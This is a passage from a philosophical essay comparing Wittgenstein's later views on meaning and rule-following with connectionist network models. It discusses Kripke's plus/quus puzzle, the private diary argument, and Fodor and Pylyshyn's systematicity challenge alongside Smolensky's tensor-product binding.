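- Multiplying them gives (+1, −1, −1, +1), which stands for "the colour is brown".
- Multiplying that result by COLOUR gives (+1, +1, −1, −1), which is BROWN again.

The network can add many such products into a single list that describes something, such as a cup of coffee. Multiplying this list by COLOUR gives BROWN mixed with noise, but BROWN is still easily the best match when the lists are long enough. The description has parts that the network can recover, though no part has its own place in the list.

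Pentti Kanerva designed a memory for long lists of this kind. Given several smudged copies of a picture, it can often produce a clean version that it never received. Wittgenstein had wondered how a sample leaf could serve as a general standard for leaves, and Kanerva's memory suggests how something like a standard could form from imperfect examples.

Daniel Rasmussen and Chris Eliasmith applied such networks to a common type of intelligence test. The first row of a grid shows one, two and three circles, the second shows one, two and three diamonds, and the third shows one triangle, two triangles and a gap. People tend to state a rule when asked how they filled the gap. The network instead computes the change that turns each picture into the next, averages these changes, and applies the average to the last picture. This produces three triangles, though the network contains no sentence like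 "add one each time".

This is rather like Wittgenstein's pupil who says "Now I can go on!" and continues a series with no formula in mind. But the researchers had already described each picture for the network by its shape and number. Dreyfus and Dreyfus had foreseen that if designers decide in advance which generalisations a network can make, it will show the intelligence they built in for that task, but not the common sense to cope with a different one.

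### Seeds and chaos

Some readers think that Wittgenstein foresaw connectionism, based on a group of remarks in *Zettel*, a posthumous collection of cuttings from his typescripts. *Wittgenstein, German Organicism, Chaos, and the Center of Life* (McDonough, 2004) quotes the first of them, remark 608, at length. In it, Wittgenstein finds nothing more natural than to suppose that no brain process is correlated with thinking. He assumes that when he talks, a system of impulses goes out from his brain. But he sees no reason why this system must reach any nearer to "the center", and he asks whether its order could come "out of chaos" instead.

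He compares this with strange plants whose seeds always grow into the kind of plant they came from, although nothing in a seed corresponds to the plant it will become. If poppy seeds and daisy seeds were exactly alike inside, a botanist with a microscope couldn't tell what would grow from a given seed, but anyone who knew which plant had produced it could.

The next remarks apply this to the mind. Wittgenstein recognises a man he met years ago and remembers his name. At 610 he asks why anything must have stayed behind in his nervous system in the meantime. He adds that if the possibility that nothing did conflicts with our idea of causation, it was "high time" for that idea to change. At 613 he suggests that a natural law might connect the first and last states of a system without covering anything in between.

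McDonough says in *Spengler, Wittgenstein and the Emergence of Language and Thought* that Mills and Martin Davies both take remark 608 to anticipate connectionism. Their reading is understandable, since a network can store a name without holding it in any single unit or connection. But the name is still stored as a physical trace. Two networks with the same design, weights and current state will respond to the same input in the same way, unless something random intervenes, whereas Wittgenstein describes two seeds that are alike inside yet reliably grow into different plants. Raleigh adds that connectionists study psychological abilities by modelling the brain, but remark 609 suggests that some of these abilities may be impossible to study physiologically.

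A different remark by Wittgenstein, from 1948, suits the connectionists much better, and Dreyfus and Dreyfus use it as the epigraph to their essay. He wrote that people might one day conclude that the nervous system contains no *copy* corresponding to a particular thought or memory. Hopfield's network rebuilds memories from its weights without storing a copy of them.

McDonough thinks the debate about chaos in the brain rests on a misreading. The impulses in remark 608 go *out* from the brain, so he argues that any centre they continue towards must lie outside it. He identifies this centre with everyday human activity. On his reading, the "chaos" is the variety of human life, and the history of the seed stands for human history, an idea he traces to the historian Oswald Spengler. One of his reasons for this reading is that a theory about the brain would break Wittgenstein's ban on philosophical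 theories.

This reading fits the *Investigations* well and explains why the seed's history matters. But it is hard to reconcile with remark 610, where Wittgenstein asks explicitly about his nervous system. The ban on theories is also weak evidence, because Wittgenstein didn't always follow his own rules for philosophers. Raleigh considers a related reading, in which two people with identical brains could have different thoughts because their surroundings differ, as with "water" on Putnam's distant planet. He replies that Putnam's two speakers would still make the same sounds and movements in the same circumstances, whereas the seeds grow into visibly different plants.

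Raleigh concludes that Wittgenstein meant what he wrote, that orderly thought and behaviour may have no physical order behind them. Raleigh finds this incredible given modern neuroscience. His reading seems the best of the three, though it is the least flattering to Wittgenstein. It implies that Wittgenstein disagreed with connectionism rather than anticipating it, because he asks why remembering should require a trace at all, while connectionists offer an account of what the trace could be.

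### Correcting a pupil and correcting a network

Another reason to doubt the kinship is that a network is a mechanism whose patterns, according to connectionists, represent things. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot objects that this keeps parts of the picture of the mind that Wittgenstein attacked. We can apply Wittgenstein's test from the *Blue Book*, which is to bring the inner item into the open. If we printed the numbers in Anna's pattern for "coffee" on a card and handed it to her, she would have no idea what to do with it. A distributed pattern has no more meaning by itself than a red patch or a word in Fodor's inner language.

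A connectionist can reply that nobody has to read the pattern, because it simply has effects on other units. This is a good reply, but Fodor said the same about his inner sentences, so on this point connectionism is no closer to Wittgenstein than Fodor's theory is.

Training looks like a stronger parallel. Wittgenstein calls the way children first learn language *Abrichtung*, a German word for training animals, and his builders drill their children much as researchers drill a network. But the error signal that corrects a network only measures how far its output is from a target. If a researcher sets "goed" as the target for the past tense of "go", the network will learn it as readily as "went".

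A child may at first be no better placed, but in time she can correct herself, ask why "goed" is wrong, and tell her father that he has made a mistake. Raleigh stresses this side of Wittgenstein's view. Writing 1002 after 1000 is the correct way to go on adding two partly because it belongs to a practice of counting that has a purpose and in which people accept correction from others. A network's error signal is part of such a practice only because researchers who already know how to count or form the past tense chose the targets.

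The difference matters when a network does something unexpected. Suppose a network trained to detect people later responds to a pattern of shadows. Christiansen and Chater (1993), in *Symbol Grounding*, argue that its training examples fitted "person" and "person or pattern of shadows" equally well, so it may have learned the second concept and made no mistake, instead of learning the first and misapplying it. Dreyfus and Dreyfus raised the same doubt, and thought that to generalise as we do, a network might have to share our needs and emotions and have a body that can be hurt. They concluded that if Wittgenstein is right, people are "much more holistic than neural nets".

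Models that learn from text depend less on a researcher's choice of targets, because they learn from what people wrote. Their training data contain many corrections, objections and explanations. This brings them closer to the practice, but training still rewards a model for predicting the next word whether the writer was right or wrong.

Christiansen and Chater also deny that network states are better connected to the world than ordinary symbols. The patterns inside a network reflect the structure of its inputs, but a programmer has usually prepared those inputs, and we could interpret them as being about something else. Thirty years later, Christiansen was more impressed by how much models could do without such a connection. He and Contreras Kallens call it a paradox that models with no senses capture so many facts about meaning. They tentatively suggest that generations of speakers have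 shaped language to suit human minds, and that the models pick up the resulting statistical patterns. A follower of Wittgenstein could welcome this explanation, since it attributes the models' success to the habits of a community.

### Who understands the word?

The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the Wittgenstein scholar Peter Hacker object to a way of speaking that connectionists share with most brain scientists. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), they argue that people think, remember and understand, and that it makes no sense to say that a brain, or part of one, does so. It is like saying that a cogwheel, rather than the whole clock, keeps time. They call this mistake the mereological fallacy, from the Greek word for "part".

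If they are right, Anna understands the word "coffee", but no network in her head does. She shows that she understands it when she orders a coffee, complains that it is cold or explains the word to a child. Connectionists could accept this and say that the network enables her to understand the word. Their experiments would be just as informative as before, and they would only have to give up the idea that they had found her understanding inside her.

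The objection is less clear when a network runs a whole machine, because then nobody is ascribing to a part what belongs to the whole. Wittgenstein says in the *Investigations* that we say only of a human being, and of what is like one, that it thinks, which leaves open how like a human being a machine would have to be. Vázquez Hernández (2020), in *Wittgenstein and the Concept of Learning in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that "learning" is a family resemblance word whose uses for pupils and for programs belong to one family. We can therefore properly say that a program has learned something without implying that it has a mind. This seems right about "learn", which people also apply to worms, but it doesn't follow that "understand" applies to programs as readily.

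### What follows about causes, and about meaning

Networks most strongly support Wittgenstein's claims that people use "game" without a definition and continue a series without consulting a formula. His opponents could reply that the definition or formula must be somewhere in the speaker, perhaps unconsciously, since otherwise her success would be inexplicable. A network that produces "wept" from "weep" with no stored rule makes this "must" hard to defend. It shows that people's success isn't enough to prove that they have such rules, though they may still have them. So the parallels about definitions and rules hold for the causal claim, at least as possibilities.

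This also has some bearing on what meaning is. Fodor argued that his language of thought hypothesis was the only serious explanation of thought, and the usual case for saying that words inherit their meanings from inner symbols assumes that psychology needs such symbols. If networks can explain thought without them, that case loses a premise. But this is no reason to prefer Wittgenstein's account to the view that a word's meaning is its place in a learned space of patterns, since that view also places meaning in something inner.

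The parallel about context is the easiest to overstate, because the two kinds of context differ. In a network, the context of "coffee" is whatever else is active at the time, while for Wittgenstein it includes ordering, brewing, paying and sending back a cold cup. Sensitivity to the first kind may help explain how Anna copes with the second. The parallel about training has a similar limit. Repeated correction may well be how a speaker's brain comes to work as it does, but the practice determines what counts as a mistake, and the error signal depends on that standard already being in place.

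Finding a connectionist network in someone's brain wouldn't prove the later Wittgenstein's account of meaning, because his account could also survive the discovery of a different mechanism. Suppose neuroscientists discovered sentences in a language of thought in Anna's brain, showing that Fodor was right about the mechanism and the connectionists were wrong. Anna would still order coffee as she did before, and her brother would still correct her if she used the word "coffee" for tea. Wittgenstein would have no reason to change his account of what she means by "coffee".

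## Can anything inside a speaker settle what the speaker means?

Wittgenstein argues against the natural idea that, if neuroscientists found inner sentences in Anna's brain, those sentences would settle what she means by "coffee", however she went on to use the word. He starts with something much simpler than an inner sentence, a picture in the mind.

### A picture of a cube

Suppose Anna hears the word "cube" and a drawing of a cube comes into her mind. She then points at a triangular prism, a solid shaped like a tent, and calls it a cube. Wittgenstein says at remark 139 of the *Investigations* that he chose this example because we can easily imagine a method of projection on which the picture fits the prism, even though Anna seems to have gone against her picture. The rule might be that a solid fits the drawing if it has at least one square face, in which case a prism with square sides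 would fit. This would be an odd way to use the drawing, but nothing in the drawing rules it out. Similarly, a picture of an old man walking up a steep path with a stick would look the same if he were sliding down it.

Wittgenstein thinks the picture of the cube seems to force one use on us only because no other use has occurred to us. He suggests that the compulsion is at most psychological, not logical.

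Adding the method of projection to the picture doesn't settle how Anna must apply it. She might imagine two cubes with lines joining their corners, as a diagram of how to compare the drawing with a solid. But she could apply this diagram in more than one way too, just as the lawyer could apply her diagram of how to read her toys in more than one way. According to remark 141, we can tell which method someone has in mind in two ways, by the picture that occurs to her and by what she does with it over time. The two can clash, but only because people normally apply such pictures in a certain way and we expect her to do the same.

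Fodor could accept all of this, since on his theory inner sentences have their effects without anyone reading them. To answer him, Wittgenstein needs to show that these effects don't settle the meaning either.

### Pianolas, looms and ideal machines

The holes in the pianola's roll have the right effect only on an instrument in good condition. As Raleigh explains, Wittgenstein draws a parallel with people, for whom the sense of an order would be its effect on an obedient man. But an obedient man is one who does what the order means, so we can't use his behaviour to explain the meaning unless we can identify him in some other way.

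Defining good condition as the condition most pianolas are in avoids mentioning meaning, but the definition fails. If damp got into nearly every pianola in the country, the sounds the damp ones made would still be wrong.

The Jacquard loom, invented in 1804, weaves its pattern according to the holes in a chain of punched cards. Wittgenstein compares asking how thought works with asking how such a loom uses its cards. The cards can't settle what a speaker means any more than the pianola roll can, though he saw the appeal of thinking that a mechanism could. When Anna says "I believe it's going to rain", we may feel that her words only hint at the belief, and that a description of the mechanism behind them would express it fully. But if somebody punches a hole in the wrong place, the loom weaves the resulting stripe as readily as the rest of the cloth, and only someone who knows which pattern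 the weaver wanted can call the stripe a flaw.

In remarks 193 and 194 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein explains why a mechanism can still seem to settle everything in advance. Suppose an engineer shows a student a drawing of a wheel joined by a rod to a piston, and the student works out how the piston will move. Neither considers that the rod might bend or melt. They are using the drawing as a symbol for one particular way of moving, just as we can use "the twenty-fifth number in the series 1, 4, 9, 16" to give someone the number 625. Only this symbolic machine's movements are completely determined, since the rod in a real machine can bend. If we confuse the two, we imagine that a real machine already contains all its future movements, like things lying in a drawer.

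The claim that a mechanism in Anna's brain contains every correct use of "plus" rests on the same confusion. Her brain gets tired, makes slips and will one day stop. An ideal adding mechanism does none of these things, but only because we have stipulated that it always adds. If we use the ideal mechanism to explain what she means, we are relying on a rule that we put into it ourselves.

### Plus and quus

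Wittgenstein applies the point to a pupil who has learned to add two and has practised with numbers up to 1000. When his teacher tells him to continue past 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012, and insists that he is going on in the same way. She says that she meant him to write 1002 after 1000. But when she gave the order, she wasn't thinking of that step, or of writing 100,036 after 100,034. Wittgenstein accepts that she would have said "1002" if anyone had asked. He compares this to saying that she would have jumped in if someone had fallen into the water. Such a claim is true, but it doesn't describe a mental act in which she had already gone through all the steps.

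In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke turned the problem on the speaker's own past. Suppose Anna has never added a number as large as 57. (Everyone has some such limit, and a low one keeps the arithmetic easy.) Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, which Kripke calls "quus":

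- If *x* and *y* are both less than 57, *x* quus *y* is *x* + *y*.
- Otherwise, *x* quus *y* is 5.

| Numbers | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 55 and 55 | 110 | 110 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

There are 57 × 57 = 3,249 ways to pair the whole numbers from 0 to 56. Even if Anna had worked out all of them, her answers would fit both functions. So if she wants to go on using "plus" as she always has, why shouldn't she say 5?

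Kripke calls the sceptic's suggestion wild, but it isn't logically impossible, so there ought to be some fact about Anna that makes it false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the sceptic lets her appeal to anything in her past behaviour or her mind, and assumes she remembers it perfectly. If she still can't find the fact, the sceptic concludes that there is no such fact.

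Anna may reply that she learned a general method, which is to count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count them all. This gives 125 if by "count" she meant *count*. But she has never combined heaps this large, so the sceptic can say that by "count" she meant counting except where one of the original heaps had 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5. If she explains "count" by a further rule, the sceptic can reinterpret the words of that rule too.

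A mental image of two heaps coming together doesn't settle what Anna means any more than the drawing of the cube does. A special feeling whenever she adds wouldn't help either, because no answer to 68 + 57 follows from a feeling. The more tempting reply, that she meant plus because that is the simpler hypothesis, also fails. Simplicity helps us choose between hypotheses about what the facts are, but the sceptic is asking which fact the two hypotheses are about. Besides, Anna doesn't find out what she means by comparing theories of her past behaviour.

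### What Anna would have said

The most popular answer is that Anna was disposed to say 125. Nobody had asked her for 68 + 57, but she would have given the sum if asked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that conceptual role theories and causal theories of content both explain meaning by such dispositions. They therefore face a serious problem if this answer fails.

Kripke's first objection is that Anna's dispositions are finite. A number with ten billion digits would take over three hundred years to read at one digit a second, so she has no disposition to add it to anything. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for numbers like these. Simon Blackburn replied that a glass can be disposed to break on Alpha Centauri even though it will never be there, so perhaps Anna has dispositions for numbers she will never reach. Paul Boghossian answered that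 the glass would still be an ordinary glass on Alpha Centauri, but Anna might need a brain the size of the universe to add those numbers. With such a brain she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that doesn't mean she has the talent now.

People are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will say that 19 + 19 is 28, because she writes down the 8 of 18 and then adds only 1 and 1. We want to say that this is wrong. But if her dispositions determined what she meant by "plus", she would mean a function for which 28 is the right answer. Causal theories faced much the same difficulty with Anna and the folded jumper. Jared Warren has proposed counting only the answers she gives in normal conditions, when she is sober, rested and clear-headed. But that doesn't help if she forgets to carry even then. And if a clear-headed person answers 125, she may mean plus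 and be right, or mean quus and be wrong. It is hard to see how to rule out that she means quus and has made a mistake without assuming that she means plus.

Kripke's third objection is that a disposition concerns what Anna *would* say, whereas if she means plus, 125 is what she *should* say. Philosophers disagree about whether meaning puts speakers under an obligation, but most who deny it accept that some answers are correct and others incorrect. The objection about mistakes requires only that distinction. That objection is probably the most damaging of the three, because it applies equally to words like "cat", which don't involve infinitely many numbers.

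### Agreement with other people

At remark 201, Wittgenstein states the paradox that "no course of action could be determined by a rule", since we can interpret the rule to fit whatever anyone does. We can also interpret it to conflict with whatever anyone does, so there is neither accord nor conflict. If this is true of "plus", it is true of every word, and Kripke's sceptic concludes that "the entire idea of meaning vanishes into thin air".

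Kripke found this conclusion intolerable, and he attributed to Wittgenstein what he called a sceptical solution. On this solution, no fact about Anna makes her mean plus, but other people may still say that she does if her answers agree with theirs often enough, especially in easy cases, and if her mistakes are of a familiar kind. Someone who gets 115 for 68 + 57 has forgotten to carry, and we can still say that she means plus, but we wouldn't say this of someone who answers 5. The practice is useful because it helps us decide whom we can deal with. If a grocer charges 5 pence in total for two items priced at 68 and 57 pence, we can't rely on him to add up a bill.

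Kripke presented all this as "Wittgenstein's argument as it struck Kripke" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein*), not as an exact report of Wittgenstein.

Taking the right answer to be whatever the community says does not solve the problem, because communities are finite too. Some numbers are so long that even all the people who will ever live, taken together, have no disposition to add them, and everyone could make the same mistake. Wright (1984) still accepted his earlier conclusion that a community is ultimately no better off than a speaker with a private language where objective meaning is concerned, which is roughly meaning that fixes the correct use of a word whatever anyone's verdict. Explaining meaning by people's dispositions to use words therefore has the same problem as explaining it by an inner mechanism.

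Kripke avoids this objection, because he doesn't identify the right answer with the popular one. But his solution relies on the rule that we can say Anna means plus when her answers agree with ours. A sceptic can suggest that we have always used "agree" in a way that, starting next Tuesday, will require something different. Kripke has already given up the facts about meaning that would prove the sceptic wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy develops a general version of this sceptical objection, and it is hard to see how Kripke's sceptical solution can survive it.

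### A diary with one word in it

Wittgenstein also considers a speaker who can't rely on a community. In remark 258, he imagines keeping a diary of a certain sensation by writing "S" in a calendar on each day he has it. He can't define "S" in other words, and the sensation has no natural expression, such as a groan, from which others could learn what "S" means. (A secret code wouldn't be private in this sense, because somebody could crack it.) So he tries to give "S" a meaning by concentrating on the sensation while he writes the letter.

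This is the clearest case of a meaning that comes entirely from within the speaker. As Hopkins explains, it tests the view that each speaker gives words their meanings by a mental act, which seems especially plausible for words like "pain". Locke held a similar view about words in general.

A week later the diarist has a sensation and writes "S" again. He can only go by whether it seems to be the same sensation. Whatever seems right to him will be right, so Wittgenstein concludes that "here we can't talk about 'right'".

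Wittgenstein's worry is that nothing would count as discovering that the diarist had made a mistake. Poor memory alone isn't the problem, since it can affect public words too. Two friends could name a tree "T" and both misremember the next day which tree it was. But they may be able to discover their mistake, for instance if they know that T was an oak and there is only one oak in the wood. The diarist can't check one memory of the sensation against another. In remark 265, Wittgenstein compares this to someone who is unsure when a train leaves and tries to picture the page of the timetable. The picture confirms the time only if it is accurate, and the real timetable can show whether it is.

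At remark 270, Wittgenstein gives "S" a use. The diarist finds that whenever he has the sensation, an instrument shows that his blood pressure has risen, so he can now tell without the instrument when it is rising. Wittgenstein says that it then makes no difference whether he has recognised the sensation correctly. That seems too strong, because if he writes "S" and his blood pressure hasn't risen, it would be reasonable to think that he has mistaken some other sensation for S. But he didn't have this check before, and he has it now because "S" is connected with something other people can observe.

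The diary argument is stronger against Locke than against Fodor. Locke's ideas are hidden from everyone except their owner, but a scientist could in principle find out when one of Fodor's inner symbols occurs in Anna's brain and what effects it has. The argument also doesn't show that following a rule takes a whole community. At remark 243, Wittgenstein imagines people who speak only in monologue and says that an explorer might manage to translate them. When he calls following a rule a custom, at 199, he denies that someone could have followed a rule on only one occasion in history, but he doesn't clearly deny that a solitary person could follow one for years.

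### Signposts

The philosopher John McDowell thinks Kripke misread Wittgenstein. Immediately after stating the paradox, Wittgenstein says it rests on a misunderstanding, because "there is a way of grasping a rule which is *not* an *interpretation*".

Wittgenstein's example is a signpost. Someone could take it to point in the opposite direction to its finger, and a row of signposts would not exclude every odd reading. Yet walkers hardly ever interpret a signpost; they go the way it points, as they have learned to do. Wittgenstein adds that an explanation needs a further explanation only if someone would otherwise misunderstand it. We can imagine a person who checks for an abyss behind her front door each time she goes out, but being able to imagine this doubt doesn't mean that we have it.

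According to McDowell, Kripke's sceptic assumes that whatever is in Anna's mind needs an interpretation before it can fit one answer rather than another. On that assumption, nothing in her mind can settle what she means, since each interpretation needs another. If we drop the assumption, we can say that Anna learned to add, that she means plus, and that 125 is therefore right. It is a fact that she means plus, although we can't explain that fact without appealing to meaning. Kripke had briefly considered the idea that meaning plus is a primitive state, unlike any other, and called it desperate because it left the nature of the state "completely mysterious".

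McDowell seems right that the sceptic demands too much, because Kripke never showed that facts about meaning must consist of facts of some other kind. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, we can drop the assumption about interpretation and still ask what makes 125 correct and 5 incorrect. McDowell suspects that anyone who feels the need to ask this is confused. Yet Anna couldn't add as a baby and can now, and asking what has changed isn't obviously confused.

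His reply may also help the other side. If Anna can grasp a rule without interpreting it, perhaps an inner symbol can have a meaning without anyone interpreting it, as Fodor thought. McDowell could answer that people, unlike the symbols in their brains, are trained and take part in customs.

### Help from nature

Ruth Millikan, as Raleigh notes, explicitly offered her theory of biological functions as an answer to this problem. The theory is attractive because a heart can malfunction even if nobody interprets it. A sceptic might claim that the function of hearts is to pump blood until 2100 and then stop, which fits how every heart has behaved so far. But earlier animals survived because their hearts pumped blood, and the year 2100 played no part in their survival, so Millikan can say that a heart that stops when 2100 begins has failed.

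This is harder to apply to "plus". None of Anna's ancestors survived because they could add 68 and 57, so any biological function here has to come from a general capacity to learn, together with her lessons, which used only small numbers. Evolutionary history can also fit several descriptions of a function, as with the frog that snaps at flies. Millikan's theory distinguishes working properly from breaking down, which a description of the pianola's workings could not do, but the distinction may not be fine enough to separate plus from every version of quus.

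The American philosopher David Lewis thought that some ways of going on are more natural than others, whatever anyone thinks about them. To define quus we have to add an exception, which is why he called quadding "worse by a disjunction". In his view, Anna means plus because it is the most natural function that fits the way she uses the word. Most people would say something similar before reading any philosophy. But Boghossian doubts that the same notion of naturalness can cover both physical properties and mathematical functions. It would also be strange if what Anna means depended on how natural a function is, since people usually know what they mean without investigating that.

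### Which task did the network learn?

The doubt about the network that responds to shadows as well as to people is very like Kripke's, even though a network contains no stated rule that anyone could misinterpret. Dreyfus and Dreyfus ask what counts as an input of the same type as the training examples. Unless something settles this, we can't say whether an unexpected output is a failure to generalise or a success at a different task.

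The simplest adding network is one unit with two inputs. If its activity equals its net input and both weights are 1, its output is the sum of the two numbers. Suppose a researcher trains such a unit with the delta rule on all 3,249 pairs of numbers below 57. Plus and quus give the same target for every pair, so she will end up with the same weights whichever function she has in mind. If she then enters 68 and 57, the output is 125.

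The network's output for 68 + 57 couldn't have been 5, because connection weights that give the right sums for small numbers also give them for large ones. But this doesn't make 125 correct. A freight office might want a machine that adds the weights of two crates but prints 5, its code for "send by rail", if either crate weighs 57 kilos or more. In that office, 125 would be a mistake. In the grocer's shop next door, the same answer from an identical network would be right, because the two businesses use their machines for different things.

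Raleigh quotes a similar example from Wittgenstein, in which a calculating machine comes into existence by accident. An animal walks over its keys, and the machine gives the product of 25 and 20. Wittgenstein doubts that the machine has calculated anything, because he thinks it essential to mathematics that people also use its signs outside mathematics.

Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by limiting which functions a network can learn, so that after enough examples only one of them fits. But the researchers are then applying their own standard of what is reasonable. Dreyfus and Dreyfus compare the problem to the "continue this sequence" questions in intelligence tests. These questions all have more than one possible answer, but most people share a sense of which answer is simple and reasonable. This shared sense helps explain why Anna and her teacher agree that 1002 comes after 1000. It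 doesn't by itself make them right, just as two networks that agree because the same designer built them could both be wrong.

### A point about meaning, not about mechanisms

In remark 198, Wittgenstein separates the question of how people came to follow signposts from the question of what following one consists in. He suggests that a signpost is connected with his actions because he has learned to react to it in a particular way. An objector complains that this answers only the first question. Wittgenstein replies that he has also said that someone follows a signpost only where there is a regular use of signposts, a custom.

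The rule-following problem is about what meaning consists in, so it doesn't count against the hypothesis that Anna adds by processing inner sentences, or that her brain settles into learned patterns. Raleigh argues that the language of thought could still explain how a finite brain copes with endlessly many new sentences, even if we need a separate theory of what the inner symbols stand for. A psychologist might also discover exactly what goes wrong in the brain of someone who says that 19 + 19 is 28. This would explain her answer and might help her teacher, but the psychologist must already know that the answer is wrong before looking for the cause of the mistake.

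The argument is strongest against anything we can describe completely without saying how it ought to work, such as an image, a feeling, a punched card or a set of weights. It is weaker against theories like Millikan's that appeal to a thinker's history. But those theories already accept that what is inside Anna now doesn't settle what she means, since on their account an exact duplicate of her with no history would mean nothing.

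Meaning as use can face the same problem. If we describe use as a series of sounds and movements, it fits as many rules as a mechanism does. Wittgenstein's descriptions of use include people correcting one another and treating some answers as mistakes, so they already contain the idea of correctness. This isn't a difficulty for McDowell, who isn't trying to explain meaning in other terms. But Horwich wants to explain meaning by regularities in what speakers accept, so Kripke's problem is as serious for him as it is for Fodor.

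## Does combining words require structured inner symbols?

Kripke's problem is about what Anna means, and it leaves open how she understands a sentence she has never heard before. Fodor thought only inner sentences could explain this. His argument is the strongest reason for thinking that speech needs a specific kind of inner mechanism.

### Learning English from a phrase book

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn imagine someone who learns English by memorising an enormous phrase book. He might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because he learns each phrase separately. Native speakers never have gaps like this. Anyone who can say in English that John loves Mary can also say that Mary loves John, and the same seems to be true of thinking these things. Fodor and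 Pylyshyn call this systematicity. It doesn't extend to vocabulary, since people can know the word "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer".

*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, a 2026 paper, uses the example "Ann introduced Bill to Claire". With 100 names, there are 100 × 99 × 98 = 970,200 sentences of this form about three different people. The phrase book would need an entry for each, but a speaker who knows the names and the word "introduced" understands them all.

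We can set out the argument in four steps:

1. Thought is systematic. It is probably also productive, which means that there is no limit in principle to how many different thoughts a person could have.
2. Inner symbols with reusable parts explain this, if thinking responds to the way the parts are arranged.
3. The representations in a network either have such parts or lack them.
4. If they lack them, the network doesn't explain systematicity. If they have them, the network is only a way of building a language of thought out of nerve cells.

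Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that connectionism is no rival to the language of thought. Brian McLaughlin later restated the last two steps of their argument as a dilemma in *Systematicity redux*.

A machine that writes inner sentences on a tape illustrates the second step. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" consist of the same three symbols, so a machine that has the parts for one has the parts for the other. A network could instead have one unit for "A and B" and another for "A". Activity in the first unit switches on the second, so the network infers A from A and B. But "A and B" is only a researcher's label for the unit. No part of the unit means A, and the network would run in the same way with different labels. Spreading the representation over many units doesn't change this unless parts of the pattern also represent something.

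Such a network could have strange gaps. It might infer "John went to the store" from a sentence about John and one or three other people, but not from one about John and two others. It might draw such inferences only from premises it had acquired on a Tuesday. A connectionist can build a network without these gaps, but Fodor and Pylyshyn ask why only networks without them occur in nature.

Fodor and Pylyshyn put less weight on productivity, because connectionists can deny it. Rumelhart and McClelland pointed out that people can hardly follow "the man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which means that the girl hit the boy, who kissed the man, who moved. Fodor and Pylyshyn blame limited memory, and note that people easily follow "this is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat". But their main argument doesn't depend on who is right about this, since a person with only a few hundred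 thoughts could still think systematically.

### Smolensky's grids

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, answered the challenge with some simple algebra. He distinguishes roles, such as being the one who loves (the "agent") or the one who is loved (the "patient"), from the people who fill them. Roles and fillers are both patterns of activity, so we can write them as lists of numbers:

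- John is (1, 0) and Mary is (0, 1).
- Agent is (1, 0) and patient is (0, 1).

If we just add John's pattern to Mary's, we get (1, 1) for both sentences and can't tell who loves whom. Smolensky therefore ties each person to a role first, by multiplying every number in the person's pattern by every number in the role's pattern. The result, an "outer product", is a grid with a row for each number in the first pattern and a column for each number in the second. Adding the two grids gives the representation of the sentence. (The verb would have a role of its own, which we can leave out here.)

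| | John as agent | Mary as patient | "John loves Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First row | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Second row | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

| | Mary as agent | John as patient | "Mary loves John" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First row | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Second row | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

To find the lover, we multiply each row by the agent pattern, number by number, and add up the products. For "John loves Mary", the first row gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1 and the second gives 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0, so the result is (1, 0), the pattern for John. The same calculation for "Mary loves John" gives (0, 1), the pattern for Mary.

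In this example, each number still stands for one person in one role, but the method works just as well with distributed patterns. Suppose that John is (1, 1), Mary is (1, −1), agent is (0.6, 0.8) and patient is (0.8, −0.6). The grid for "John loves Mary" now has 1.4 and 0.2 in its first row and −0.2 and 1.4 in its second. Each of these numbers is the sum of a part from John and a part from Mary. Multiplying the grid by the agent pattern still gives (1, 1), which is John, and multiplying it by the patient pattern gives (1, −1), which is Mary.

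If the patterns for the two roles are too similar, the method's answer to "who is the lover?" is John with some of Mary mixed in. Smolensky proves that a different multiplier can remove Mary from the answer, as long as no role's pattern is a weighted sum of the others. The confusion is worse when a network holds two thoughts at once, because the grids for "John loves Mary" and "Bill loves Sue" add up to the same total as those for "John loves Sue" and "Bill loves Mary". Smolensky can avoid this by tying John to a more specific role, such as "lover of Mary", which the network builds from simpler patterns.

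### An alternative to symbols, or a way of building them?

Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, was not persuaded. He observed that Smolensky's vectors "encode Classical trees", the branching diagrams grammarians use to show the parts of a sentence. If these trees explain why thought is systematic, the explanation is Fodor's own. But it is hard to see how the trees could cause anything if they aren't in the network.

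Under Fodor and Pylyshyn's strict definition of symbols, the parts of an inner sentence must be physical parts of the brain state, just as the word "John" is a physical part of the written sentence "John loves Mary". The arrangement of those parts must also cause what happens next. Nobody could find a separate "John" in the grid of 1.4s and 0.2s, so the grid is not an inner sentence by this definition.

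A network can also use such a structure without taking it apart. In 1994, Lars Niklasson and Tim van Gelder stored whole logical formulas as single patterns. They trained a network to turn the pattern for "P implies Q" directly into the pattern for "not P, or Q", whereas a conventional program would first extract P and Q. According to Steedman, in *Connectionist and Symbolic Representations of Language*, the network handled familiar symbols in new positions, although the philosopher Robert Hadley had doubts about the statistics. Steedman is cautious about how far this result extends, because reasoning at any length requires a system to pick the right premises from many and search for a proof, and thinking may become symbolic at that point.

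Smolensky denied that he was merely implementing symbols. He thought an implementation might run faster and survive more damage than an ordinary program, but would be just as brittle when something unexpected happened. In his view, the network should process the grid for a sentence by satisfying many loose constraints at once, instead of applying rules to it one at a time.

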